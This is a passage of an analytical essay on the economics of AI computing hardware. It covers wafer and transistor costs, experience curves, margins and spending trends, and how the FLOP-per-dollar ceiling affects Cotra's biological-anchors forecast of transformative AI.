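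IBS, a consultancy that Tom's Hardware cites, gives a similar figure of $28 billion for a 2-nanometre factory of that size, up from $20 billion for a 3-nanometre one. Tom's Hardware's *TSMC commits another $100 billion to Arizona* gives a much higher cost relative to capacity, $25 to $35 billion for only 20,000 wafers a month. The cost of building in Arizona may explain part of the gap.

The increase is partly due to manufacturers being able to reuse less equipment. At the last major transition they reused 60% to 70% of their tools, according to Bajarin. The newest generations change the shape of the transistor and move the power supply to the back of the chip, which makes many older tools useless.

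The industry has paid for its factories so far by concentrating production. Companies such as Nvidia design chips but own no factories, and Taiwan's TSMC makes chips for many of them, so it can keep expensive equipment in use and spread the cost of research over many customers. TSMC typically spends 30% to 50% of its revenue on factories and equipment. It spent $40.9 billion in 2025, according to TrendForce's *TSMC Flags Significantly Higher Capex Over Next 3 Years* (2026), and in July 2026 it raised its 2026 plan to between $60 billion and $64 billion. That is a little under 40% of revenue at the second quarter's rate of sales, so TSMC can afford the increase as long as its sales keep growing. Tom's Hardware's *Analyzing TSMC's fab expansion roadmap* reports that the company has been building or converting nine factory sections a year instead of its usual four.

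### The cost of a transistor

A more expensive wafer need not make transistors more expensive:

cost per transistor = cost of a wafer ÷ number of working transistors on it

For decades the number of transistors on a wafer grew much faster than the wafer's cost. The economist Kenneth Flamm calculates that the cost of making a transistor fell by 20% to 30% a year while transistors shrank regularly, so it halved every two to three years.

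Industry sources disagree about when this ended. Zvi Or-Bach, who runs a company that develops three-dimensional chips, argued in 2014 that transistors had stopped getting cheaper at the 28-nanometre generation, which dates from 2011. Or-Bach has a commercial interest in that conclusion, but Milind Shah of Google also told an industry conference in 2023 that the cost had stayed flat since that generation. The website Live in the Future combined estimated wafer prices with published transistor densities and found a continued fall, from $2.77 per billion transistors at 28 nanometres to $0.97 at 3 nanometres in 2022. Even on those figures, the cost halved only every 7.3 years from 2011 to 2022, compared with every 3.5 years from 2004 to 2011.

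Live in the Future estimates that the cost per transistor then rises by 22% in the 2-nanometre generation, because it assumes a wafer price of $30,000. But PhoneArena relays a report that these wafers cost only 10% to 20% more than the previous generation's $20,000. The gain in density is also uncertain. Live in the Future uses 23%, while Tom's Hardware's *TSMC's 2nm process will reportedly get another price hike* gives 15%. The table shows the change in cost per transistor for each combination of wafer price and density gain.

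| Price of a 2-nanometre wafer | With 15% higher density | With 23% higher density |
|---|---|---|
| $22,000 | −4% | −10% |
| $24,000 | +4% | −2% |
| $30,000 | +30% | +22% |

*Change from the 3-nanometre generation, if the share of working chips stays the same.*

The cost of a transistor is now falling very slowly at best, and it may be rising. In Bajarin's model, the cost for large AI chips rises from about $5.40 per billion transistors in the 5-nanometre generation to about $11 in TSMC's coming A16 generation. These figures are much higher than Live in the Future's because Bajarin allows for defective chips and for the lower density that large chips achieve in practice. The H100, for example, has about 100 million transistors per square millimetre, well below the 171 million that Live in the Future assumes for 5 nanometres. Bajarin trusts the direction of the trend more than its level.

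Manufacturers also don't expect relief from rising costs soon. TechSpot reports that TSMC plans to raise prices by up to 10% in 2027 on both old and new chip generations. AMD's technology chief, Mark Papermaster, expects transistor density to keep rising for some years, but no longer at the same cost, according to TechPowerUp.

This matters less for the price of AI computation than it seems to, because the transistors that do the arithmetic make up little of the cost of an AI chip. Epoch AI's *NVIDIA’s B200 costs around $6,400 to produce, with memory accounting for half* puts the silicon for calculation at less than 15% of the production cost, compared with $2,900 for memory and $1,100 for joining the parts together. If that silicon doubled in cost or became free, the cost of making the chip would change by less than 15%. Across chips from four designers, Epoch AI estimates that memory's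 share of component costs rose from 52% in early 2024 to 63% in late 2025. Cheaper memory would therefore help more than cheaper transistors, but memory bandwidth per dollar has doubled only about every nine years.

### Experience curves

Optimists can reply that costs fall as manufacturers gain experience. In 1936 the aircraft engineer Theodore Wright found that the labour needed to build an aeroplane fell by about 20% every time the total number built doubled. The general rule is now called Wright's law:

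cost of a unit = cost of the first unit × (cumulative output)^−b

The learning rate, which is the fall in cost for each doubling of cumulative output, equals 1 − 2^−b. Wright's 20% corresponds to *b* = 0.32. At that rate, making computation a million times cheaper would take

ln(1,000,000) ÷ −ln(0.8) = 62 doublings of output

If buyers keep spending the same amount while the price falls a millionfold, they get a million times as much computation each year. That provides about 20 doublings of this growth, and higher spending has to provide the rest. The next table assumes that yearly output grows at the same rate as cumulative output, as it does under steady exponential growth.

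| Learning rate | Doublings of output for six orders of magnitude | Required rise in yearly spending |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 62 | 4 × 10^12-fold |
| 30% | 39 | 460,000-fold |
| 40% | 27 | 140-fold |
| 45% | 23 | 9-fold |

The result depends almost entirely on the learning rate, which has been much higher for computing than for aircraft manufacturing. The cost of computation fell by eleven orders of magnitude from the 1960s to 2020. If real spending on computers rose between 100-fold and 1,000-fold over that period, the learning rate was between 42% and 44%. If it stayed in that range, cutting the cost by six more orders of magnitude would require spending to rise between 12-fold and 43-fold, which is only 3% to 5% a year over 75 years.

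Such estimates are uncertain because one can get almost any learning rate by choosing what to count as output. In Epoch AI's data, for example, quarterly spending on AI chips rose about 16-fold between early 2023 and the end of 2025, from $3.8 billion to $60 billion, while performance per dollar rose 2.5-fold. The computing power bought each quarter therefore rose about 40-fold. If cumulative output rose as much, the learning rate was only 16%. But the factories that make AI chips had already made enormous numbers of chips for phones and computers, so the manufacturers' relevant experience grew much less than 40-fold, which implies a higher learning rate.

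Wright's law also can't show that rising output caused the fall in cost. When output grows exponentially, cumulative output does too, so a cost that falls at a steady rate over time also falls by a steady percentage with each doubling of cumulative output. Forecasts based on time and on cumulative output differ only when growth in output changes. Experience with present methods can't take a chip past its energy limit, however many chips the industry makes.

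### Lower profits and longer service lives

Nvidia's B200 costs about $6,400 to make and sells for roughly $32,000, a gross margin of about 80%. If Nvidia sold it at cost, the price would fall fivefold, or by 0.7 orders of magnitude. Nvidia can't go quite that low for long, because the margin also pays for software and for designing the next chip.

The saving is smaller for a whole data centre, because Epoch AI's estimate of the manufacturing cost covers only the module that holds the chip. One commenter on *Slowdown After 2028* expected a one-time fourfold gain as Nvidia's margin disappeared. Another replied that in a data centre that draws one gigawatt, Nvidia's products account for about $22 billion of the total cost of about $50 billion. The other servers and networks cost about $12 billion, and the buildings and power equipment about $16 billion. Cutting the Nvidia portion by 80% would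 lower the total by about a third. The highest estimate in the discussion is a 60% reduction in the total, which would make the data centre 2.5 times cheaper.

Nvidia's suppliers make profits too, and TSMC's gross margin reached 67.7% in the second quarter of 2026. But TSMC's work accounts for at most about $2,000 of the cost of a B200, so giving up the whole margin would save at most about $1,400, or 4% of the chip's selling price. TSMC also uses that margin to pay for its next factories, so losing it to competition would delay future chips.

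Longer service lives, for which Cotra allowed a factor of two, would save more. Interest limits the saving, because an owner pays for the chip at the start. At 8% interest, hardware that lasts three years costs 39% of its price per year, and hardware that lasts twelve years costs 13%. Even a chip that never wore out would cost 8% per year, only 4.9 times less than one that lasts three years.

The table applies both kinds of saving to the gigawatt data centre. Nvidia would give up its 80% margin, the computing hardware would last twelve years instead of three, and the buildings would last thirty years instead of fifteen.

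| | Present yearly cost ($ billion) | Yearly cost after all savings ($ billion) |
|---|---|---|
| Chips, servers and networks | 13.2 | 2.2 |
| Buildings and power equipment | 1.9 | 1.4 |
| Electricity at five cents per kilowatt-hour | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Total | 15.5 | 4.0 |

*Interest is 8% a year; repairs and staff are left out.*

These savings would make computation 3.8 times cheaper, a gain of 0.6 orders of magnitude. For silicon to reach its energy limit at 16 bits, hardware has to become about 1.4 orders of magnitude cheaper, on top of the gains in energy efficiency. The savings would cover less than half of that reduction, and cheaper manufacturing, mostly of memory, would have to provide the rest.

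Manufacturers could make similar savings if they stopped introducing new generations of chips, since they would no longer need to replace factories early. TSMC often spends 40% to 60% of its revenue on factories, equipment and research. If it never had to invest again and passed on the whole saving, wafer prices would fall by a factor of 1.7 to 2.5. Research is only about a tenth of revenue, so spreading it over twice as many years would lower prices by about 5%. The industry can make these savings only once, and the largest would arrive only after chips have stopped getting much better.

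### If AI spending stops growing

Growth in AI computation depends heavily on growth in spending. *Slowdown After 2028*, which Vladimir Nesov posted on an internet forum in 2025, calculates that the computing power of the largest training systems was growing 3.55-fold a year, while their cost was growing 2.35-fold. At that pace a single system would cost $140 billion in 2028 and $770 billion in 2030. Nesov thought nobody would pay $770 billion unless AI had become far more useful by then. Once spending levels off, computing power can grow only as fast as performance per dollar, about 1.4-fold a year. Nesov projected 2,000-fold growth over the six years to 2028. Repeating that growth at the slower rate would take 22 years.

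One commenter objected that even 1.4-fold a year might be too optimistic. Chip sales pay for the ever-increasing research that better chips require, so efficiency gains might drop to almost nothing if spending on chips levels off. Nesov answered that the long trend in price-performance had outlasted many predictions about its causes, and that the research funded by this decade's boom had not yet produced results. Another commenter expected 1.4-fold a year to continue until 2045, with the speed of each square millimetre of chip growing about 1.25-fold a year and the rest coming from cheaper manufacturing and lower margins. The objector replied that rising investment had driven past gains in transistor density, but conceded that phone sales might fund enough research.

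Bloom and colleagues' figures suggest an answer between these positions, with progress slowing a great deal but not stopping. If the number of researchers stayed at today's level, the rule derived from their data implies that the doubling time would lengthen gradually from 2.5 years to 5 by the mid-2040s and almost 13 by 2100. Computation would become 3.6 orders of magnitude cheaper over the whole period. If research fell to half its present level and stayed there, the gain would still be about 2.5 orders.

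The rule may be too optimistic for an industry with such large fixed costs. A company can't build half of a new generation of factories, so a fall in sales could cancel a whole generation. Bajarin argues that AI is the first market big enough to absorb the rising cost per transistor, and that without it the industry would have hit a much harder limit. TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, expected in July 2026 that demand would stay very strong until 2029 or 2030, but was unsure whether it would dip before then. A slump of a few years would hardly affect a forecast for 2100, but a permanent loss of AI customers could keep the industry from reaching the ceiling even if physics allowed it.

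### AI systems that do chip research

If AI systems can do the work of chip researchers, the industry can do far more research for the same money. Davidson built this possibility into a model based on Cotra's, which assumed that hardware would improve along a fixed curve. In Davidson's model, progress depends on how much research people and AI systems do, and each further gain takes more research than the last. As AI takes over more tasks, research speeds up, which leads to better chips and more capable AI.

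Davidson guesses that AI able to do 20% of the cognitive tasks in AI research would speed it up about 1.3-fold, and that AI able to do 40% would speed it up 1.8-fold. If chip research responds in the same way, the 208 years of research that separate today's chips from Cotra's ceiling shrink to 160 or 116 years. Reaching the ceiling by 2100 without more human researchers would take an average speed-up of 2.8-fold. If AI did its share of the work instantly and people did the rest at their usual pace, AI would have to take over about 64% of the tasks:

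speed-up = 1 ÷ (1 − share of tasks automated) = 1 ÷ (1 − 0.64) = 2.8

Davidson also gives reasons why the effect could be smaller. The tasks that AI can't yet do delay the rest, new hardware researchers need years before they contribute, and doubling the number of researchers less than doubles their output because they duplicate one another's work. Production is slow to expand because the supply chain for AI chips is complex. In the full version, Open Philanthropy's *Takeoff speeds report*, Davidson notes that prices might even go back up for a time, because AI systems worth trillions of dollars would create a large demand for chips.

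AI systems had begun to contribute to chip design by 2025. In May of that year Google DeepMind described AlphaEvolve, a system in which language models propose changes to computer code and automatic tests select the best. It found unnecessary bits in an arithmetic circuit that engineers had already optimised, and Google adopted the change for an upcoming TPU. In October 2025 Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, said the company's models had made parts of its own chip much smaller. He added that human designers could have found the same improvements, but might have needed another month. Both examples come from the companies that sell the AI, and they are stronger evidence that it saves designers time than that it makes chips cheaper.

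Both cases also concern circuit design, where software can check a proposal within hours. Research on manufacturing is slower to automate, because engineers have to test a new process on real wafers, which take months to make. Manufacturing has also contributed more to recent progress in chips. The commenter who broke down that progress attributed a gain of about 1.25-fold a year to denser transistors and only 1.1-fold to Nvidia's designs. AI would have to improve factories, materials and memory as well as circuits to produce a lasting change in the price of computation.

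AI can speed up research, but it can't change the energy that a silicon transistor needs to switch reliably. The central estimate of silicon's limit at 16 bits is 3.6 orders of magnitude above the level of late 2025. By the rule used above, that gain would take about 74 years at today's level of research, or until about 2100. Three times as much research would bring silicon to its limit in 25 years, around 2050. More research on silicon would achieve almost nothing after that, and Davidson expects hardware progress to become much harder near the limits of the current technology. The remaining two orders of magnitude below Cotra's ceiling would still require another kind of hardware. AI systems doing research might develop it decades earlier than people would, but only if physics allows a device that is more efficient than silicon and cheap to make.

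## How much would an AI forecast change if the ceiling were wrong?

The ceiling hardly affects Cotra's forecast for the next few decades, but it greatly affects the forecast for 2100. Lowering it by one order of magnitude takes about six percentage points off the chance that anyone can afford to train a transformative AI system by then. The dates people now discuss depend much more on other inputs, above all on how fast better methods reduce the computation needed for training.

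### The largest affordable training run

To isolate the effect of the price ceiling, suppose spending follows the same path whatever the ceiling is. The largest training run costs $1 billion in 2025, and that cost doubles every 2.5 years until it reaches 1% of the largest national economy's GDP. If that GDP was $21 trillion in 2020 and grows by 3% a year, spending reaches the cap in 2047 and then grows with GDP. The largest run costs $64 billion in 2040, $685 billion in 2060 and $2.2 trillion in 2100.

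The cap is high but has rough precedents. According to *Transformative AI and Compute*, Cotra compared it with the Manhattan Project and the Apollo programme, which she estimated cost around 0.5% of American GDP for four years. She thought AI would be valuable enough to justify twice that share.

Multiplying spending by FLOP per dollar gives the largest affordable run. The table keeps Cotra's starting price, halving time and logistic curve, and changes only the ceiling.

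| Ceiling (FLOP per dollar) | Orders of magnitude above 2020 | Largest run in 2040 (FLOP) | In 2060 | In 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^20 | 3 | 1.3 × 10^30 | 6.7 × 10^31 | 2.2 × 10^32 |
| 10^23 | 6 | 1.6 × 10^30 | 4.2 × 10^33 | 2.2 × 10^35 |
| 10^24 (Cotra's) | 7 | 1.6 × 10^30 | 4.5 × 10^33 | 2.2 × 10^36 |
| 10^26 | 9 | 1.6 × 10^30 | 4.5 × 10^33 | 1.8 × 10^38 |

*Before algorithmic progress. The level in 2020 is 10^17 FLOP per dollar.*

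Even the lowest ceiling shrinks the largest run by only a fifth in 2040. By 2060 it shrinks the run 66-fold, but raising the ceiling from six orders of magnitude to nine still changes the run by only about 6%. In 2100 the largest runs under the highest and lowest ceilings differ by a factor of about 800,000.

Whether such differences matter depends on how much computation a transformative system needs. The highest of Cotra's six estimates, the evolution anchor, is based on the computation done by all nervous systems throughout evolution. It puts the requirement at about 10^41 FLOP with 2020 methods. Cotra assumed algorithmic progress could reduce this by at most five orders of magnitude, to 10^36.

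Under Cotra's ceiling, the largest run reaches 10^36 FLOP in about 2083. Raising the ceiling to 10^26 brings that date forward by only five years. Lowering it by one order of magnitude, to 10^23, delays the date by some seventy years, to the 2150s, because the largest run in 2100 is still 4.5 times too small and can grow only as fast as GDP from then on. With a ceiling of 10^20, the delay would be centuries.

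These results depend partly on the logistic curve, in which growth slows only near the ceiling. If the growth rate is instead proportional to the number of orders of magnitude left before the ceiling, the ceiling affects prices from the start. Its effect in 2040 is still modest, with the largest run only 2.3 times as large under a nine-order ceiling as under a three-order one. In 2060 the shape of the curve matters more than the height of the ceiling. With the ceiling at 10^24, the largest run is one-thirteenth as large under the gradual slowdown as under the logistic curve, while raising the ceiling from 10^23 to 10^26 changes the largest run by a factor of 2.4 at most.

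### Is the forecast just Moore's law?

The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist argued that Cotra's elaborate model adds little to its assumption that Moore's law will continue, meaning here that computation will keep getting cheaper. If it does, somebody will eventually be able to afford any finite amount of computation, even enough to re-run evolution. On this view, the model's conclusion for 2100 follows almost directly from its price forecast.

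To support the argument, nostalgebraist varied how much cheaper computation became and left everything else alone.

| Total fall in the price of computation after 2020 | Orders of magnitude | Chance that the computation for transformative AI is affordable by 2100 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 34% |
| 864-fold (144 × 6) | 2.9 | 52% |
| 86,400-fold (144 × 600) | 4.9 | 66% |
| 8.6 million-fold (Cotra's forecast) | 6.9 | 78% |

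The step from 34% to 52% covers nearly three orders of magnitude, because the 34% assumes that computation gets no cheaper at all. Some readers attributed the increase to a sixfold gain beyond Cotra's 144-fold estimate, which would make the model look absurd. Throughout the table, the chance rises by six or seven points for each order of magnitude, as one would expect of a model that spreads its estimate of the required computation over more than twenty orders.

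The central estimate of silicon's limit at 16 bits is five orders of magnitude above the 2020 level, which corresponds in the table to a chance of roughly 66% by 2100. A successor to silicon that made computing cheap enough to reach Cotra's ceiling would raise that chance by about 12 percentage points. Even free computation would raise it only to about 88%, partly because the model assigns some probability to none of its six estimates being high enough.

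Scott Alexander writes in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* that he never quite understood the objection. He treats the continuation of Moore's law as one background assumption among many, like the assumption that no meteor strikes the Earth first. Given those assumptions, the model is still useful because it calculates when transformative AI would arrive. He adds that advanced AI now seems likely to come before Moore's law breaks down, so the assumption has turned out not to matter much.

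The comparison with a meteor is poor. Forecasters can leave out meteors because everybody agrees that a strike this century is very unlikely, but nobody has similar grounds for assuming that computing prices will halve every 2.5 years for half a century. That assumption accounts for 44 of the 78 percentage points, so nostalgebraist is right about the forecast for 2100. The objection is too strong, though, if it means that the model contains nothing else, because higher spending and better algorithms alone still give a 34% chance.

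Alexander is right about the near term. One defender of the report, who disclosed a personal tie to Cotra, had already argued that varying the ceiling by seven orders of magnitude, an enormous range for one input, barely changes the forecast for the next ten or twenty years. The defender also argued that the ceiling wasn't arbitrary, because physics limits it from above and ordinary technological progress limits it from below. Those limits are real, but the central estimate for silicon and Cotra's ceiling both fall between them and differ by a factor of 100.

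The objection has more force against a claim Karnofsky based on Cotra's work. His Cold Takes post *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines* presents the method as useful for setting limits on timelines rather than for giving a precise date. In a passage quoted in *A comment on Ajeya Cotra's draft report on AI timelines*, Karnofsky says that even the extreme milestones at the high end, such as the evolution anchor, will probably become affordable this century. He presents this point as depending on fewer assumptions than the rest, but it depends heavily on the ceiling, because the evolution anchor is out of reach in 2100 if the ceiling is even one order of magnitude lower. The comment notes that Cotra's own conservative assumptions don't bring that anchor within reach by 2100 either.

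### One halving time or a range of them

Marius Hobbhahn thought the fixed halving time, and a similar fixed rate for algorithms, made the model overconfident. He wanted probability distributions that change over time. The next table shows FLOP per dollar for a range of halving times, with the starting level and the ceiling kept at Cotra's values. The shortest halving time is Epoch AI's fitted trend for 2023 to 2025, and the longest is the median from the forecasting tournament.

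| Halving time (years) | FLOP per dollar in 2040 | In 2060 | In 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7 | 1.8 × 10^20 | 3.9 × 10^23 | 1.0 × 10^24 |
| 2.5 | 2.6 × 10^19 | 6.5 × 10^21 | 1.0 × 10^24 |
| 4.1 | 5.1 × 10^18 | 1.5 × 10^20 | 1.1 × 10^23 |
| Highest ÷ lowest | 36 | 2,600 | 9 |

For 2040, the halving time matters far more than the ceiling. By 2100, the ceiling has narrowed the range to a factor of nine, so the forecast looks more certain for 2100 than for 2060. This false precision comes from using one fixed ceiling, and using a distribution of ceilings would remove it.

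A distribution of halving times alone would not have changed the final probabilities much, however. If 1.7 and 4.1 years are the ends of a 90% interval, FLOP per dollar in 2050 has a standard deviation of about 0.8 orders of magnitude. Cotra's estimate of the required computation is already much more uncertain (six percentage points per order implies a standard deviation of about 6.6 orders), so combining the two widens the result by less than 1%. By contrast, 25 years of algorithmic progress at 30% a year cut the computation needed by 2.9 orders, while 200% a year would cut it by 11.9 if nothing limited it. A distribution that covered both rates would have shown Cotra that her forecast was most sensitive to algorithmic progress.

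More uncertainty can make early dates more likely as well as late ones. *A comment on Ajeya Cotra's draft report on AI timelines* argues for a wider and later forecast. One reader replied that widening the forecast also adds probability at its early end, which should raise the chance of transformative AI by 2030.

### The superforecasters' inputs

Hadshar ran Cotra's model with alternative inputs from just over thirty superforecasters in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. The optimistic and pessimistic rows below combine their median estimates for the 5th and 95th percentiles.

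| | FLOP per dollar at the start | Halving time (years) | Orders of magnitude gained in 75 years | Year in which prices would reach the ceiling | Chance by 2050 | Chance by 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra (2020) | 4 × 10^17 | 2.5 | 9.0 | 2078 | 46% | 78% |
| Superforecasters, optimistic | 1.5 × 10^18 | 2.6 | 8.7 | 2075 | 32% | 71% |
| Superforecasters, median | 7 × 10^17 | 4.1 | 5.5 | 2109 | 20% | 60% |
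| Superforecasters, pessimistic | 3.6 × 10^17 | 7.5 | 3.0 | 2186 | 7% | 31% |

*Orders gained and dates assume steady growth from 2025. The last two columns also use each group's forecasts of spending and algorithmic progress.*

Computing prices would reach Cotra's ceiling this century only if the optimistic superforecasters are right. At the median halving time, prices are still more than a factor of four short of it in 2100, so the ceiling has little effect. At the pessimistic end, a dollar buys only about 4 × 10^20 FLOP by then, so it makes no difference whether the ceiling is 10^22 or 10^26.

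The superforecasters looked more pessimistic than they were because they and Cotra answered different questions. The tournament's question was about the retail price of a widely used processor at release, whereas Cotra allowed for the discounts that large companies get. She also counted gains specific to AI, such as shorter number formats, which were irrelevant to the tournament's question.

Spending explains more of the gap in the final probabilities than prices do. The optimistic superforecasters have almost the same halving time as Cotra and a higher starting level, yet their chance by 2050 is 14 points lower, mostly because of spending. The median superforecaster expected the largest training run to cost $35 million in 2024 and its cost to double every 8.4 years, which would bring it to about $300 million in 2050. The spending path above reaches $510 billion that year, about 1,700 times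 as much, while the price forecasts for 2050 differ only about sevenfold. Hadshar also finds that growth in spending is the largest single cause of the difference.

By 2023, developers had already spent more on one training run than the tournament's superforecasters expected by the end of 2024. Cotra's forecast of $1 billion for 2025 was higher, but she became less confident in it in 2022.

With the median inputs, Cotra's model gives a chance of about 35% by 2070 and a median date of about 2090. The superforecasters didn't believe that either. When asked directly, they gave a median chance of 3.75% for transformative AI by 2070, where "transformative" meant that the world economy grows by more than 15% in a single year. They gave a 13% chance of AI that could cheaply replace human labour or transform the world to a similar degree. The price of a FLOP can't explain such a large disagreement.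 The superforecasters evidently rejected the idea that enough computation would soon lead to such systems, and no change to the ceiling would have brought them close to Cotra.

### How the inputs have fared

In 2025 John Crox compared the inputs of Cotra's model and of Davidson's later version with measurements by Epoch AI. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* uses this comparison to conclude that the estimates of prices and spending were close, and that the large error was in algorithmic progress. Both models also left out the length of training runs, which has grown and so increased total training compute.

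The measured growth multiplies out as follows:

3.6 (physical computation) × 3.0 (algorithmic progress) = about 10.7 times as much effective computation each year

Alexander sets this against a forecast of 3.6-fold a year. That may be a slip, because 3.6 is also the measured figure for physical computation. Cotra's assumptions for the years after 2025 multiply to about 2.3, and Davidson's model assumed about 2.5. On any of these figures the forecast was far too slow, and the error compounds. Algorithms alone improved 3.0-fold a year instead of the forecast 1.3-fold. That is an error of 2.3-fold a year, which grows to 66-fold, or 1.8 orders of magnitude, in five years. The gap between silicon's central limit and Cotra's ceiling is only slightly larger, and it builds up over eighty years.

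Cotra's figure came mainly from one study of image classifiers by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown. They found that matching the accuracy of AlexNet, a well-known 2012 system, took 44 times less computation by 2019, which is a halving every 16 months. Cotra lengthened this to between two and three and a half years, reasoning that researchers can improve faster on a narrow test than on a vague goal like transformative AI. Later research supported the opposite adjustment, because progress was slower on easy tasks, where researchers had already found the simple improvements, than at the frontier. Cotra said she had spent less time on algorithms than on any other part of the model.

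The faster pace also breaks the model's cap on algorithmic progress, which has had much less attention than its price ceiling. According to *Transformative AI and Compute*, Cotra capped total algorithmic progress at between one and five orders of magnitude, depending on the anchor. Five years at threefold a year is 2.4 orders, more than she allowed the least demanding anchors in the whole century. Even the highest cap would be reached in just over ten years at that pace. If caps like these hold, most of the later gains will have to come from cheaper hardware, and the price ceiling will matter again. Otherwise, better algorithms can make up for a low price ceiling.

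When Crox put current figures into Davidson's model, the date for full automation of the economy moved from around 2040 to about 2030. Faster growth in computation and algorithms moved it only to late 2034. The rest of the shift came from Crox's estimate that the AI systems of late 2024 could already do about 2.5% of the tasks in AI research, a share that is much harder to measure than the price of a chip.

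Alexander concludes that nostalgebraist was right that a complicated model depended on one or two weakly supported inputs, but that the decisive one was algorithmic progress rather than Moore's law. He considers the approach largely vindicated, since correcting that input would have brought the forecast close to current views.

A rejoinder in February 2026 disputed this and sided with Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI safety researcher. He had argued that Cotra's biological comparisons had no connection to how AI would be built, and that some unforeseen change of method would make her calculations obsolete. The rejoinder's example is letting models reason at length before they answer, which has been common since 2024. It estimates that training GPT-5 took only about two and a half times as much computation as training GPT-4, whereas each earlier generation had taken about a hundred times as much as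 the one before. On this account, much of the recent progress came from something that Cotra's model does not measure. One reply defended Cotra, arguing that long reasoning gave roughly two years of extra progress but can't replace further growth in training, because it soon costs more than hiring a person.

The reply is probably right that the gain is limited at a given price, but the limit rises as computation gets cheaper. If a FLOP becomes a thousand times cheaper, a model can reason a thousand times longer for the same money. With long reasoning, the price of computation therefore matters for using AI as well as for training it, and Cotra's forecast covers only training.

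The rejoinder also criticizes the evolution anchor, in which nematodes, tiny worms, account for more than 90% of the computation. It argues that the total is meaningless because worms' nervous systems had no bearing on how humans evolved. Alexander answers that the highest and lowest anchors cancel out, and that the model gives almost the same dates with only one anchor, based on the human brain and tasks that take hours or days. If so, the ceiling matters less than the calculation for 2100 suggests. It has its greatest effect on the evolution anchor, which Cotra weighted at only 10% and her critics find the least convincing.

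### Short timelines and the computation available afterwards

Most current forecasts put advanced AI at a date when the ceiling hardly matters. In February 2026, *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* described opinion as ranging from the late 2020s to the 2040s. If FLOP per dollar doubles every 2.5 years from its measured level at the end of 2025, then by the end of 2048 it would be only 14% lower with a ceiling of 10^22, the central estimate of silicon's limit, than with a ceiling of 10^24. In Cotra's model, that difference changes the forecast by less than half a percentage point. Only a far lower ceiling, near 10^20, would make a real difference by then, and progress in silicon would have to stop much sooner than the physics implies.

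Most people who still expect much later dates think that present methods will fail, whereas Cotra assumed that they would work once developers had enough computation. A higher ceiling won't help if AI needs a new idea. The ceiling matters most to people who think that present methods, or something like artificial evolution, would succeed but need vastly more computation than anyone can now afford. Few people seem to hold that view today, but for those who do, changing the ceiling by an order of magnitude could shift the forecast by decades.

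The ceiling could matter much more after advanced AI arrives, because the price of computation would then determine how many AI systems the world can run. If an AI system able to do one person's work uses 10^15 FLOP/s, about the peak speed of an H100, it would perform about 3.2 × 10^22 FLOP in a year of continuous work.

| FLOP per dollar | Yearly cost of one AI worker | AI workers for $1 trillion a year |
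|---|---|---|
| 2.8 × 10^18 (end of 2025) | $11,000 | 90 million |
| 10^20 | $320 | 3 billion |
| 10^22 (silicon's central limit) | $3 | 320 billion |
| 10^24 (Cotra's ceiling) | 3 cents | 32 trillion |

The assumed speed could easily be too high or too low by a factor of ten or more, but the ratios between the rows would stay the same. At silicon's limit, AI workers would already outnumber people many times over. The last two orders of magnitude would therefore matter less for replacing human labour than for what a much larger population of AI systems might do.

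In Crox's version of Davidson's model, this stage comes quickly. Hardware improves by about four orders of magnitude in the two years around full automation, 2028 and 2029 in the central scenario. A gain of that size from late-2025 prices would go slightly past the central estimate of silicon's limit at 16 bits. Two years seems far too short for this, because a single test of a new manufacturing process takes months. But a model in which AI speeds up hardware research that much needs a ceiling far sooner than Cotra's did, and its results just after automation depend directly on where the ceiling is.

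In a passage that Hadshar quotes, Cotra says she would bet that FLOP per dollar will eventually pass her own ceiling, perhaps by several orders of magnitude. She thought optical computing was the most likely route, and that three-dimensional circuits, reversible computing and quantum computing were further off.

A low price per FLOP also applies only to as much computation as suppliers can deliver. If half of the trillion dollars in the table went on electricity at five cents per kilowatt-hour, it would buy 10,000 terawatt-hours, about a third of what the world generated in 2024. AI developers would push up the price of power long before they bought that much, and the number of AI systems would depend on how fast the world could build power stations as well as on chip efficiency.
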